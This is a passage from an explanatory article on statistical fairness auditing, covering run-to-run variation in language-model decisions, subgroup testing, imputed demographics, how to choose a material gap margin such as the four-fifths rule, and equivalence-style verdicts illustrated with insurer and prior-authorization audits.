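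AgentFairBench also shows why an auditor should run a language model more than once on each case. Morla and colleagues sent one model three identical requests at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make its answers repeatable, and got two different decisions. An auditor who runs each version of an application only once can't tell whether a different score comes from the name or from this variation.

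They therefore ran most cases two or three times. To test for a consistent difference between groups, they shuffled the group labels within each set of six versions thousands of times and checked how often the shuffled averages differed as much as the real ones. Across 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt, four differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. These results come from 24 invented applicants and five names per group, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

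Retraining a model adds further variation, which can look like serious harm to one subgroup. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined a common method for equalizing error rates and found that the hardest-hit subgroup typically lost 7.6 points more accuracy than the population as a whole. The same comparison between two ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point and data sample gave 5.6 points.

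A model's decisions can depend on how a computer does the calculations, even when nobody retrains the model. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied the numerical settings but kept the trained model, records, cutoff and audit code the same. Changing only the arithmetic, such as how a processor rounds numbers, altered at most 41 of one language model's 204,204 decisions and changed no verdicts in their planned tests.

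Zhang and Chu also tested the low-precision settings that companies often use to run models more cheaply. These settings can round the model's stored weights or switch to different software, so their effects don't come from arithmetic alone. Zhang and Chu judged whether each gap stayed within a margin of 5 points. Low-precision settings changed the verdict for 6 of the 17 gaps whose 95% interval included 5 points, and for none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

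They chose this way of dividing the verdicts after seeing the results, but a second language model showed the same pattern under a rule fixed in advance, where 2 of 5 verdicts changed on one side of the division and 0 of 15 on the other. In an exception at a different cutoff, a verdict changed even though its interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, excluded the margin. All six changes were also among the 17 verdicts closest to the 5-point margin, so closeness to the margin would have predicted them equally well.

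At low precision, the second model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which was enough to pass. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the gaps were 5.7 and 5.4 points, and both failed. The low-precision version passed mainly because it selected more people, which is a poor reason to call it fairer. No setting changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. Still, auditors should test the version of a system that applicants will face.

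### Testing many subgroups

Auditors can't avoid the problem of multiple groups by testing only broad ones. Suppose a system selects 40% of black men and white women, and 60% of black women and white men. If the four subgroups are the same size, the selection rates are 50% for both races and both sexes, and an audit that tests race and sex separately would find no gap.

But each additional subgroup is smaller and adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 subgroups, a p-value must be below 0.001 instead of 0.05, which raises the multiplier in the formula from 2.8 to about 4.1. For the group with 60 qualified applicants, the minimum detectable gap would rise from about 15 points to 21.

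In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed more efficient methods and applied them to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false-positive rate more than 5 percentage points above the average. A false positive here is someone the software labelled high-risk who did not reoffend within two years.

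The audit flagged subgroups using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false, in this case to 10%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 50 subgroups, the threshold is 0.002 for the smallest p-value, 0.004 for the second, 0.02 for the tenth, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that subgroup and all those ranked before it. Applied to 6,781 people, the method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young, which a comparison by race alone would have hidden.

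Cherian and Candès use a stricter standard for certifying that a system performs adequately for a subgroup than for flagging that it doesn't. They calculate bounds for all subgroups at once, so that the chance that any bound is wrong is, for example, only 10%. They reason that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, which is less plausible when a flag leads to a penalty instead of a closer look.

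Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore propose different tests for formally declaring a violation and for giving early warnings. If a subgroup's true gap is exactly at the margin, the test for declaring a violation flags it 5% of the time in large samples. With the settings they illustrate, their most sensitive test for early warnings flags it about 13% of the time but misses fewer real violations.

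None of these methods can make up for a lack of data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a subgroup as unresolved if it is too small to test. Counting a nonsignificant gap as a pass rewards small samples, as it does in treatment research. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) instead proposes fairness measures that reward developers for collecting more data.

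### When nobody recorded the groups

Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data, to prevent deliberate discrimination. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives this as an example of a legal protection that can make disparities harder to measure. Auditors therefore commonly estimate race or gender from other information, such as names.

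Wrong guesses about group membership can hide most of a gap, especially when one group is small. Suppose a system selects 60% of a majority group of 9,500 people and 40% of a minority group of 500, and the auditor guesses wrong for 10% of each group. The auditor then labels 1,400 people as minority members, but 950 of them belong to the majority. The selection rate is about 54% among people labeled as minority members and about 60% among everyone else, so a 20-point gap looks like a 6-point one. Collecting more data without improving the guesses only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

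With several groups, the errors from guessing race are harder to predict. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that regressions using guessed race mix the effects of different groups, in proportions that depend on who gets mistaken for whom. An auditor can't assume that the measured gap is a smaller version of the true one.

It helps to keep the probabilities instead of turning them into definite labels. If a person has a 60% chance of belonging to a group, labeling them a member ignores the 40% chance that they are not. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested the effect on census income data. Definite labels reduced the measured disparity by more than half for one combination of group differences and by about a tenth for another. For the combination that the data could measure best, the probabilities gave an estimate of 3.4 points, close to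 the 2.8 points calculated from people's recorded groups. But this works only if the probabilities are accurate for the people in the audit.

Missing labels may matter less for choosing between methods of reducing a gap. Tomar hid some or all of the demographic labels while training models, and the audit's recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8%. However, Tomar still used the complete labels to measure the gaps, which an auditor with missing labels can't do.

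## How should the size of a material fairness gap be chosen?

Someone has to decide how large a fairness gap must be to count as material, even when better data narrows the interval around it. Most statistical methods leave that decision to the user. For example, the tests that Tang and colleagues propose require the auditor to first choose a margin that suits the legal, ethical or practical setting. Fan and Wang (2026) point out in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that fairness software can report a four-point gap in true-positive rates, but not whether four points justifies changing the system.

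A margin could come from at least five sources. Each resembles a way of judging treatments, and they can give very different numbers.

| Source of the margin | Closest clinical method | Example of a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Kendall's margin of one standard deviation | a selection ratio of 0.8 |
| Judgement of affected people | the minimal important difference | a gap of 3% to 9% |
| The process being replaced | comparing a new treatment with the existing one | no worse than the recruiters' gap |
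| Spread of the measure | the half-a-standard-deviation rule | 0.3 standard deviations |
| Cost of harm | weighing a treatment's benefits against its side effects and price | 1 point for a group of 50,000 |

### The numbers built into software

Many developers of fairness software have copied the four-fifths rule. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a model-building tool with a default threshold ratio of 0.8, where a ratio above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8) also counts as biased. Users of Aequitas, an open-source auditing tool, choose their own margin, but the example in its *Understanding Output* passes ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. The documentation for *fairness_check*, a function in the R package fairmodels, also gives 0.8 as the default.

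The fairmodels package originally measured differences between groups, but version 0.2.0 switched to ratios to follow the four-fifths rule, according to the changelog from its publisher, ModelOriented. In R-bloggers' *What is new in fairmodels?*, the developer explains that this American rule was the only one they could find. They asked lawyers in Poland and elsewhere in Europe and found no equivalent there, but 0.8 seemed "a good tangible boundary".

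The 80% threshold has a weak basis even in the United States. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces it to Californian guidance from 1972 and finds no official justification for it. By one account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. The officials enforcing the guidance couldn't realistically run significance tests, so the first test was a simple ratio. When federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, the EEOC faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them.

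Other common values are no better supported. Fairlearn, an open-source library, can limit gaps while it trains a model. Its default limit is 0.01, and the only reason the documentation gives for it is compatibility with older versions. The limit applies to the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ by 2 percentage points if they are equal in size, or by about 1.1 if one makes up 10% of the data. HexDocs' *Fairness Metrics Specifications* has a default of 0.1 for differences in calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) uses 0.05 as an illustration, under which rates of 60% and 56% pass and rates of 60% and 52% fail. It leaves the real choice to policy.

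Even a single product can apply two standards. IBM's fairness check passes a model with a ratio of 0.85. But if the user asks the same tool to optimize for both accuracy and fairness, it penalizes that model because it accepts only ratios between 0.9 and 1.11.

Using one ratio for every measure also produces odd results. Aequitas applies the user's margin to error rates as well as selection rates. With the example margin, false-positive rates of 80% and 99% pass because their ratio is 1.24, even though they differ by 19 percentage points, while rates of 1% and 1.3% fail over a difference of 0.3 points.

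Using a conventional number has some advantages. An organization that commits to a published number before it sees its results can't choose the number to make its system pass, and readers can compare audits that use the same one. Kendall's margin of one standard deviation had the same advantages. But a researcher who runs an equivalence test has to enter a margin, and so knows that there is one, while someone who clicks "evaluate fairness" may never learn that the software has chosen a margin for them. The Fairlearn library's own *Common fairness metrics* warns that the four-fifths rule is wrong for many uses and advises people to start from the harms a system could do.

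### Asking the people affected

In two studies, University of Glasgow researchers asked members of the public who weren't AI specialists how much unfairness they would accept from a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people accepted an average gap of 9.3% between groups. Their limits varied widely (standard deviation 7.5%), and no two set the same limits for groups, subgroups and individuals.

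In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and the largest deviation they would accept. The average limits for four popular combinations of characteristic and measure were between 3.2% and 6%, but these averages come from very few people, in one case three. The limits for measures that participants designed themselves ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

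The four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of 20% of the higher selection rate, while participants in both studies mostly set limits in percentage points. Whether they were stricter than the law, as both studies describe them, therefore depends on the higher rate. If it is 50%, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, about the same as the average in *EARN Fairness*. If it is 20%, the rule allows only 4 points, and the participants were more lenient. Nobody in the 2025 study chose to compare plain selection rates, which is what the four-fifths rule does.

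This method resembles asking patients for the minimal important difference, but patients rate a change they have felt, and people don't directly feel a gap between groups. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection but can't notice that their group's rejection rate is five points higher. The participants had to choose a number in the abstract, with some help from charts and explanations.

Accepting a fairness gap also differs morally from a patient setting a threshold for their own benefit, because the burden may fall on someone else. A patient who considers a small reduction in pain not worth having gives up only their own relief. Suppose a survey includes 90 people from group A, who would accept a 10-point gap against group B, and 10 people from group B, who would accept 2 points. The average is 9.2 points, close to the 10 points chosen by the group that the gap does not harm.

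The 2025 study reduced self-interest somewhat by not telling participants how the model would rate their credit, but they still knew their age and sex. A better survey would report each group's answers separately and give the most weight to the people who would bear the burden. Small subgroups need particular attention. In *EARN Fairness*, people accepted a larger average gap between subgroups (13%) than between broad groups, partly because subgroups involve more factors. Allowing that larger gap would give young women less protection than women in general.

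People may also care about how a gap would be closed, which a single number can't capture. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed four parents and eight people with training or experience in social work. Eight of the 12 thought a fair system should have equal error rates across groups, but participants generally opposed achieving this by making predictions worse for the group with fewer errors. One wanted higher accuracy for larger groups, to help the most children, and another wanted it for children who were not white, because they seemed to be at greater risk.

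### The gap in the old process

An organization that replaces human decisions with software could require the new gap to be no larger than the old one. This has the advantage of comparing the system with what would happen without it. But a gap can grow while everyone becomes better off, as in these invented figures for qualified applicants:

| | Wrongly rejected, group A | Wrongly rejected, group B | Gap |
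|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| New system | 6% | 12% | 6 points |

An employer who insisted that the gap must not grow would keep the recruiters. As a result, 12 more qualified people in every hundred from group B would lose out, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

The rule can also be far too lenient. If the recruiters had discriminated for years and their gap was 15 points, a system with a gap of 14 would pass. When medical researchers compare a new drug with an existing one, earlier trials have usually shown that the existing drug works, but there is often no similar evidence that recruiters make good decisions. The employer may not know the recruiters' error rates, because it never found out how the people they rejected would have performed.

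If each version of a system is allowed a gap one point wider than the last version's, a 4-point gap can grow to 9 points after five updates, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original process would prevent this.

The old process seems most useful as a minimum requirement, applied to each group's error rate as well as to the gap. Using a system that makes more mistakes about group B than the recruiters did needs a very strong justification. Making fewer mistakes than they did is not enough, because another available system might do better still. If a rival product wrongly rejected 6% of group A and 7% of group B, the 6-point gap in the example would be hard to justify.

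### The spread of the scores

For scores without natural units, an auditor can set the margin in standard deviations. SolasAI (2023), a manual for a commercial auditing library, includes an example with a threshold of 30 for the standardized difference between two groups, which appears to mean 0.3 standard deviations. The manual states that it does not advise on which thresholds are appropriate.

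A margin like this is easy to calculate and can be used before anyone has chosen a cutoff. But a difference of 0.3 standard deviations can lead to substantially different pass rates. If the cutoff is at the median of the higher-scoring group, 50% of that group and 38% of the other pass. The ratio is 0.76, below the threshold of 0.8 that the same manual uses in its example for selection rates.

As with the half-a-standard-deviation rule for patients, the result also depends on who is in the sample. If an employer first removed the weakest and strongest applicants and the standard deviation halved, the same difference in points would go from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. With a margin of 0.3, a gap that had been too small to count as material would now count.

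An auditor could instead base the margin on noise, such as the variation Tomar found between ordinary retrainings of a model. Measuring this noise helps to judge whether a particular change to the model caused a loss. But a margin based on it would allow larger gaps between groups in systems whose results vary more.

Another difference from treatment research is that the spread of symptoms among healthy people gives at least some idea of what is normal, while the spread of scores among job applicants doesn't show how much unequal treatment is normal, let alone acceptable.

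### Weighing the harm against the cost of correction

Suppose that N qualified people from group B apply, and that the system wrongly rejects them more often than qualified people from group A. If g is the gap, it causes g × N extra wrong decisions. Let h be the harm from each wrong decision, and C the cost of removing the gap. Correction is worth its cost when:

g × N × h > C, or g > C ÷ (N × h)

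If correction costs $1 million, the group has 50,000 people and each wrong decision does $2,000 of harm, the margin is $1,000,000 ÷ (50,000 × $2,000), or 1 percentage point. A gap of that size causes 500 extra wrong decisions, which together do $1 million of harm.

The margin depends heavily on how much harm a wrong decision does, as it should. If a wrong decision loses someone a job and does $20,000 of harm, the margin is 0.1 points. If it denies them a $5 discount, the margin is 400 points, which no gap can reach, so a $1 million correction would never be worthwhile.

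h is also the hardest number to estimate. An employer who puts it between $500 and $10,000 gets a margin between 4 points and 0.2 points. Affected people can probably help more by helping to estimate h than by choosing a margin directly. Someone wrongly turned down for a loan knows something about what it cost them, even if they have no idea how large a gap between groups is tolerable.

C includes the harm a correction does as well as engineers' time. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, describe a large comparison of clinical prediction models in which penalizing differences between groups made performance worse almost everywhere. If a correction causes 500 new wrong decisions about people in other groups, it adds $1 million of harm to C, and the margin rises from 1 point to 2. If it also removes only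 half of the gap, the margin rises to 4 points.

This is much like weighing a treatment's benefits against its side effects and price, which the original definition of the minimal important difference deliberately set aside. A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefits and the side effects, but here the employer pays for the correction and the applicants suffer the harm. An employer that counts only its own losses, such as the value of a good employee it failed to hire, will choose a low h and get a wide margin. At the very least, the employer should publish its figures so that applicants and regulators can dispute them.

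With that condition, the cost method seems the best starting point of the five, because it is the only one that requires someone to say how a wrong decision affects a person. Kazdin asked the same question about symptom scores.

### The problem of small groups

If the group has 5,000 people instead of 50,000 and nothing else changes, the margin is 10 points instead of 1. The formula therefore allows larger gaps against smaller groups. A gap at the margin costs each qualified person an average of $20 in the larger group (1% of $2,000) and $200 in the smaller one. Small groups are also at a disadvantage because audits have the least power to detect gaps against them.

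One remedy is to limit the average loss per person instead of the total. If nobody should lose more than $20 on average because of their group, the margin is $20 ÷ $2,000, or 1 point, whatever the size of the group. But for the group of 5,000, the organization might then spend $1 million to remove a 1-point gap that does only $100,000 of harm. To accept that, one has to put people's entitlement to equal protection ahead of preventing the most harm per dollar.

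Another is to count everyone the correction would help. A software company might sell the same system to 20 employers, each with 5,000 applicants from the group. If one correction fixes the system for all of them, N is 100,000 and the margin is half a percentage point. Acting separately, each employer would have tolerated a gap of 10 points. Counting future applicants also narrows the margin, so an auditor who uses only one year's applicants will usually set it too wide.

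The organization can also look for corrections whose cost depends on the number of people. The small group's margin is wide because the $1 million cost is fixed. Suppose the organization could instead pay for a second reader to check borderline rejections, at $40 for each qualified person in the group. C would be $40 × N, so N would cancel and the margin would be $40 ÷ $2,000, or 2 points, for a group of any size. In American hiring, the reader would probably have to check borderline cases from every group to avoid a claim of direct discrimination, which would raise the cost.

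### When a small gap does large damage

As in the earlier screening example, the same difference in scores matters more when fewer people are selected. The table assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect on Cohen's scale.

| Selected from higher-scoring group | Selected from other group | Difference | Selection ratio |
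|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 7.9 points | 0.84 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 5.1 points | 0.74 |
| 5% | 3.25% | 1.75 points | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.42 points | 0.58 |

A margin of 5 points flags only the first two rows, and a ratio of 0.8 flags only the last three. In an example from the SolasAI manual, 1% of black applicants and 2.5% of white applicants receive offers. The gap is within a margin of 2 points, even though white applicants are two and a half times as likely to get an offer.

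Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) compared ratios with differences and concluded that researchers should prefer ratios unless they have a reason not to in a particular application. That seems right for scarce opportunities such as jobs. For rare errors, differences may be better because they reflect the number of people harmed. Error rates of 0.01% and 0.03% have a ratio of 3, but they differ by only two people in every 10,000.

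An auditor who has chosen a minimum selection ratio can use it to calculate a margin for the scores. For a minimum of 0.8, the average scores can differ by up to 0.25 standard deviations if the cutoff is at the median of the higher-scoring group. The limit falls to 0.11 if only the top 5% of that group pass, and to 0.08 if only the top 1% pass. A single margin for the scores, such as 0.3, can't be right for all these cutoffs.

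Moving the cutoff can also shrink one gap and widen another. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), as the cutoff rose, the gap in false-positive rates fell almost to zero while the gap in false-negative rates rose almost to its maximum. A very high cutoff produces almost no false positives in either group, so a tiny gap in that rate is not evidence of fairness. A margin should therefore be stated with the cutoff and the measure it applies to.

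Small gaps can also accumulate over repeated decisions. If a career involves five rounds of selection and the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 0.9 in each, every round meets the four-fifths rule. But the ratio of their rates of getting through all five rounds is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. To finish with a ratio of 0.8, each round would need a ratio of about 0.96.

The best-known illustration is *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation*, a 1996 paper by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich. They simulated a company with eight levels, each starting with equal numbers of men and women. As people left, those with the highest performance ratings moved up to replace them. Men's ratings averaged 0.2 standard deviations higher than women's, so sex explained only 1% of the variation in ratings. By the time new employees had replaced all the original staff, women held 35% of the top-level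 jobs. When sex explained 5% of the variation, they held 29%.

This model of a career shows that an auditor who checks one round of promotions can find a gap that looks negligible and miss most of its effect. The model is too simple to show how much of the shortage of women in any real company comes from biased ratings.

Repetition also matters when many employers use the same software. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants and their mistakes are independent, almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all ten. But if they all use one system that makes the same mistake about the same person every time, all ten reject the same 20%. Each of the system's errors then does much more harm than the loss of one job offer, so h should be higher and the margin narrower.

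### Should any gap be tolerated?

Some people think no gap is acceptable, and two of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* set their limit at zero. Two good arguments support this view in particular cases.

One argument is that nobody should have to accept a gap that is cheap to remove. The cost formula gives nearly the same answer. If the correction in the first example cost $1,000 instead of $1 million, the margin would be a thousandth of a percentage point. The First Circuit reasoned similarly in the Boston case.

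*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* repeats the common view that requiring exactly equal rates sacrifices more of a model's usefulness than is reasonable. In Fan and Wang's simulations, always correcting had an average cost of 1.505 on their scale, compared with 1.195 for acting on the size of the observed gap alone, even though they counted a missed bias as worse than a false alarm. But these results depend on the costs they assumed, and neither source addresses a gap that can be removed with little sacrifice.

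A better reply is that we often can't tell whether removing a gap will do harm. Closing a gap in one error rate may widen the gap in another. And when a measured gap is very small, the true gap may be zero or run in the opposite direction, so correcting for it could create a gap or widen one. These risks are reasons to check before acting, but they don't justify leaving a gap in place once someone has found a harmless way to close it.

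The other argument concerns direct discrimination. Suppose an auditor reads a system's code and finds a rule that deducts half a point from every woman's score. If few applicants are near the cutoff, the rule might change the outcome for three women in 100,000. That gap would fall within any plausible margin, but most people would still want the rule removed, because they object to marking women down for being women, however few lose a job as a result.

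An organization with limited money may have reason to fix larger harms first, but that doesn't make the rule acceptable. A margin is most useful when the cause of a gap is unknown, or when the gap comes from a neutral requirement that has some justification. Once an auditor knows that a system penalizes people for belonging to a group, the size of the gap affects how urgent the correction is and how much compensation people are due, but not whether to correct it.

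A margin is harder to choose for language models. AgentFairBench found small differences in how models scored otherwise identical job applications. If these differences hold up in larger tests, they will be harder to excuse than an equal gap between two real groups of applicants, who may differ in their qualifications. But a model's scores may also shift by a point or two when an irrelevant detail such as a middle initial changes, and developers may not be able to eliminate this noise entirely. The margin for such tests should be only wide enough to allow for it.

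Part of the disagreement comes from using one threshold for two purposes. A regulator with 80,000 cases needs a threshold to direct its investigators to the most serious gaps, and that threshold can reasonably be wide. An employer deciding whether its own system treats people acceptably has far fewer gaps to examine and can use a much narrower one.

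## How are an estimate and a margin combined into a verdict?

Once an organization has chosen a margin, an auditor can compare it with the confidence interval for the fairness gap. There are three possible verdicts:

- The gap is negligible if the whole interval lies inside the margin.
- The gap is material if the whole interval lies beyond the margin.
- The result is inconclusive if the interval includes the margin.

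An equivalence test is used to conclude that a difference is small enough to ignore. To conclude that a difference is large enough to matter, the data have to rule out every difference small enough to ignore, which is a stricter standard than ruling out zero.

Suppose the observed gap is 2 points and the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8. This gap would be statistically significant on an ordinary test, but the verdict depends on the margin.

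| Margin | Where the interval lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | inside the margin | negligible |
| 2 points | on both sides of the margin | inconclusive |
| 1 point | beyond the margin | material |

The gap is negligible for any margin above 2.8 points and material for any margin below 1.2. People who disagree about the margin can therefore use the same interval and may still reach the same verdict.

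Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the COMPAS data. Among defendants the software rated high-risk, African-American defendants were more likely than white defendants to reoffend, and the 90% lower limit for that gap was 2.51 points. The gap is material with a margin of 1 point but not with a margin of 3 points. Because the analysis gives only a lower limit, it doesn't show whether the gap is negligible at 3 points or the result is inconclusive.

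Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, call the three verdicts pass, fail and insufficient information. They studied the premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. After adjusting for local risk and for whether a zip code was in Chicago, they found that every insurer charged between 9% and 43% more where at least half the residents were not white.

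They used two margins. One was a 5% difference in price, from a draft Colorado regulation, and the other was a ratio based on the four-fifths rule, which allows premiums to be up to 25% higher. An insurer had to satisfy both, and all 34 failed. The verdicts for each margin on its own, calculated from the published estimates, are very different:

| Margin | Negligible | Inconclusive | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
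| 5% higher | 0 insurers | 0 insurers | 34 insurers |
| 25% higher | 17 insurers | 8 insurers | 9 insurers |

This example is more useful for illustrating the rule than for judging the insurers, because the quotes are all for one type of driver and the risk measure is an average across companies that may not match any one insurer's costs.

The verdict also depends on calculating the interval correctly. A pricing algorithm always produces the same price for the same driver, so the usual standard error, which treats unexplained variation as random noise, can be too large or too small. Huang and Hooker's corrected standard errors for the price gap were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. Their table also labels the published intervals 90%, but they extend only 1.28 standard errors on each side, which makes them 80% intervals. Recalculating them at 90% leaves the counts above unchanged.

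### Anterior's audit of its own software

Anterior sells software for prior authorization, in which American health insurers decide before a patient receives a treatment whether to cover it. The software reads the patient's records and either recommends approval or passes the request to a human reviewer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* covers 7,166 requests that nurses also reviewed, and counts any disagreement with the nurse as an error. Anterior compared error rates instead of approval rates because medical need can differ between groups.

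The margin was 5 points for every comparison. The table also shows what the verdicts would have been with narrower margins.

| Groups | Requests | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap | Margin of 5 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | negligible | negligible | inconclusive |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | negligible | negligible | inconclusive |
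| Lower and higher income | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | negligible | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | negligible before adjustment | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Anterior's main adjusted analyses also gave intervals inside the 5-point margin for sex, age and income. The income comparison is rough because Anterior inferred income from the type of insurance.

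The comparison by race is harder to judge. Its unadjusted interval is just inside the margin, but Anterior calls the result inconclusive, partly because the comparison had only 51% power to detect a 5-point gap. Low power is a weak reason on its own, since an interval inside the margin already rules out gaps larger than the margin if the method behind it is sound.

"Inconclusive" seems the right verdict, and the better reason for it is that the result doesn't hold after adjustment. Some medical guidelines produce more errors than others, and the groups may need different treatments. When Anterior adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, the three intervals were −4.72 to 5.50, −5.01 to 5.69 and −5.79 to 4.67, all of which cross the margin. Adjusting only for type of insurance gave −12.16 to 2.55. The records also omitted race for 87% of the requests and identified only 164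 as coming from non-white patients. If patients whose race is on record differ from the rest, even a narrow interval might not apply to everyone.

The margin is the weakest part of the audit. With an error rate of about 6%, one group's rate could be almost double another's and still fall within the 5-point margin. That would mean nearly 50 extra errors per 1,000 requests. Anterior describes 5 points as the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work, but doesn't say who considers it so or how the figure was derived. A 2-point margin would have produced the same verdict for sex and age and been much more convincing.

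The audit also combines two kinds of error that harm different parties. In 203 cases the software sent a request to a reviewer unnecessarily, which can delay a patient's treatment. In 230 cases it recommended approval when the nurse did not, which mainly costs the insurer money. If one group had more of the first error and another had more of the second, the differences could cancel out in the total, as in the earlier screening example. Anterior doesn't report the two errors separately for each group.

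It does acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be biased. If the software makes the same mistake as a nurse, the audit counts the software's decision as correct.

### How many people does a margin require?

An auditor can calculate in advance how many people it takes to show that a gap is negligible. If there is no true gap and the groups are the same size, the number in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

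This adapts a formula from Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, online tools for planning clinical trials. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly calling a gap negligible to 5%, and the 1.282 gives 80% power. An audit fails if its interval crosses the margin at either end, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% for each end, and 10% of a normal distribution lies beyond 1.282. For a success rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points, the formula gives 219 people per group, which matches an example from UC Davis Health.

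The table gives the numbers for an error rate of 6%. A 95% interval like Anterior's requires more people because it is wider.

| Margin | People per group, 90% interval | People per group, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 470 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 1 point | 9,700 | 11,900 |

Because the formula squares the margin, a margin one-fifth as wide requires 25 times as many people. Anterior's comparison by race, with 164 people in one group and 757 in the other, is about as informative as one with 270 in each, which is too few even for a margin of 5 points. The comparison by sex is about as informative as one with 3,100 in each group, which is enough for a margin of 2 points but not 1.

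These numbers assume that the true gap is zero, which Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* calls "optimistic". If the true gap is half a point and the margin is 1 point, the audit needs about 28,000 people per group, because it has to distinguish 0.5 from 1 instead of 0 from 1. If the true gap equals the margin, about 90% of audits that use a 90% interval will be inconclusive, however many people they include. An organization that expects its gap to be close to the margin should plan for an inconclusive result.

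### Choosing a response

An organization that gets an "inconclusive" verdict still has to decide what to do next. Fan and Wang propose a rule for choosing among four responses: correct the system now, collect more data, monitor it, or take no action. The choice depends on the size of the observed gap, the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. If the observed gap is large but the group is small, the response is usually to collect more data.

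In their simulations, Fan and Wang compared this with acting whenever the observed gap was large enough.

| | Acting on the gap alone | Four-response rule |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| Missed bias | 16.1% | 4.8% |
| Average cost | 1.195 | 0.966 |

The error rates fell sharply, but the average cost fell by only 19%. One likely reason is that a rule can avoid both errors by postponing the decision and recommending more data or monitoring. Postponing has drawbacks too, so the average cost is probably the fairer comparison, although it depends on how Fan and Wang weighted the different mistakes.

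They also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. Acting on the gap alone would have meant correcting the system in 32 of them. Of those 32, the rule recommended immediate correction in 8, more data in 20 and monitoring in 4. In two of the remaining six audits, it recommended monitoring where the gap alone would have led to no action. Nobody knows the right answer in these datasets, so the results show how cautious the rule is but not whether the caution was justified.

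The rule performs worst when serious bias is very rare. Fan and Wang tested it in five simulated settings other than the one they had used to set its thresholds. In four of them, its average loss was within 2% of the lowest achievable with thresholds chosen for that setting. In the fifth, where serious bias was very rare, its loss was 54.5% above that benchmark, though still lower than the loss from acting on the gap alone. An earlier version of the rule did better in that setting, with a loss 27.8% above the benchmark.

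Fan and Wang explain that evidence of rare bias builds up slowly, so a rule that requires a fixed amount of evidence delays the verdict. Meanwhile, a biased system can continue to harm people. They suggest combining data from several sources, deliberately sampling more people from small groups, or acting as a precaution when waiting would be too harmful. Precaution seems especially important for decisions that are hard to reverse.

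"No action" is also a looser category than "negligible". Fan and Wang use it when the evidence doesn't currently support intervening, which could be because evidence is scarce. An organization should tell the public that a gap is negligible only if the interval is inside the margin.

### Audits that stop early

Ordinary confidence intervals are designed for a single look at the data. If an auditor calculates a 95% interval ten times as records accumulate at a steady rate, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true gap is about 19%. Stopping at the first definite verdict makes mistakes more likely.

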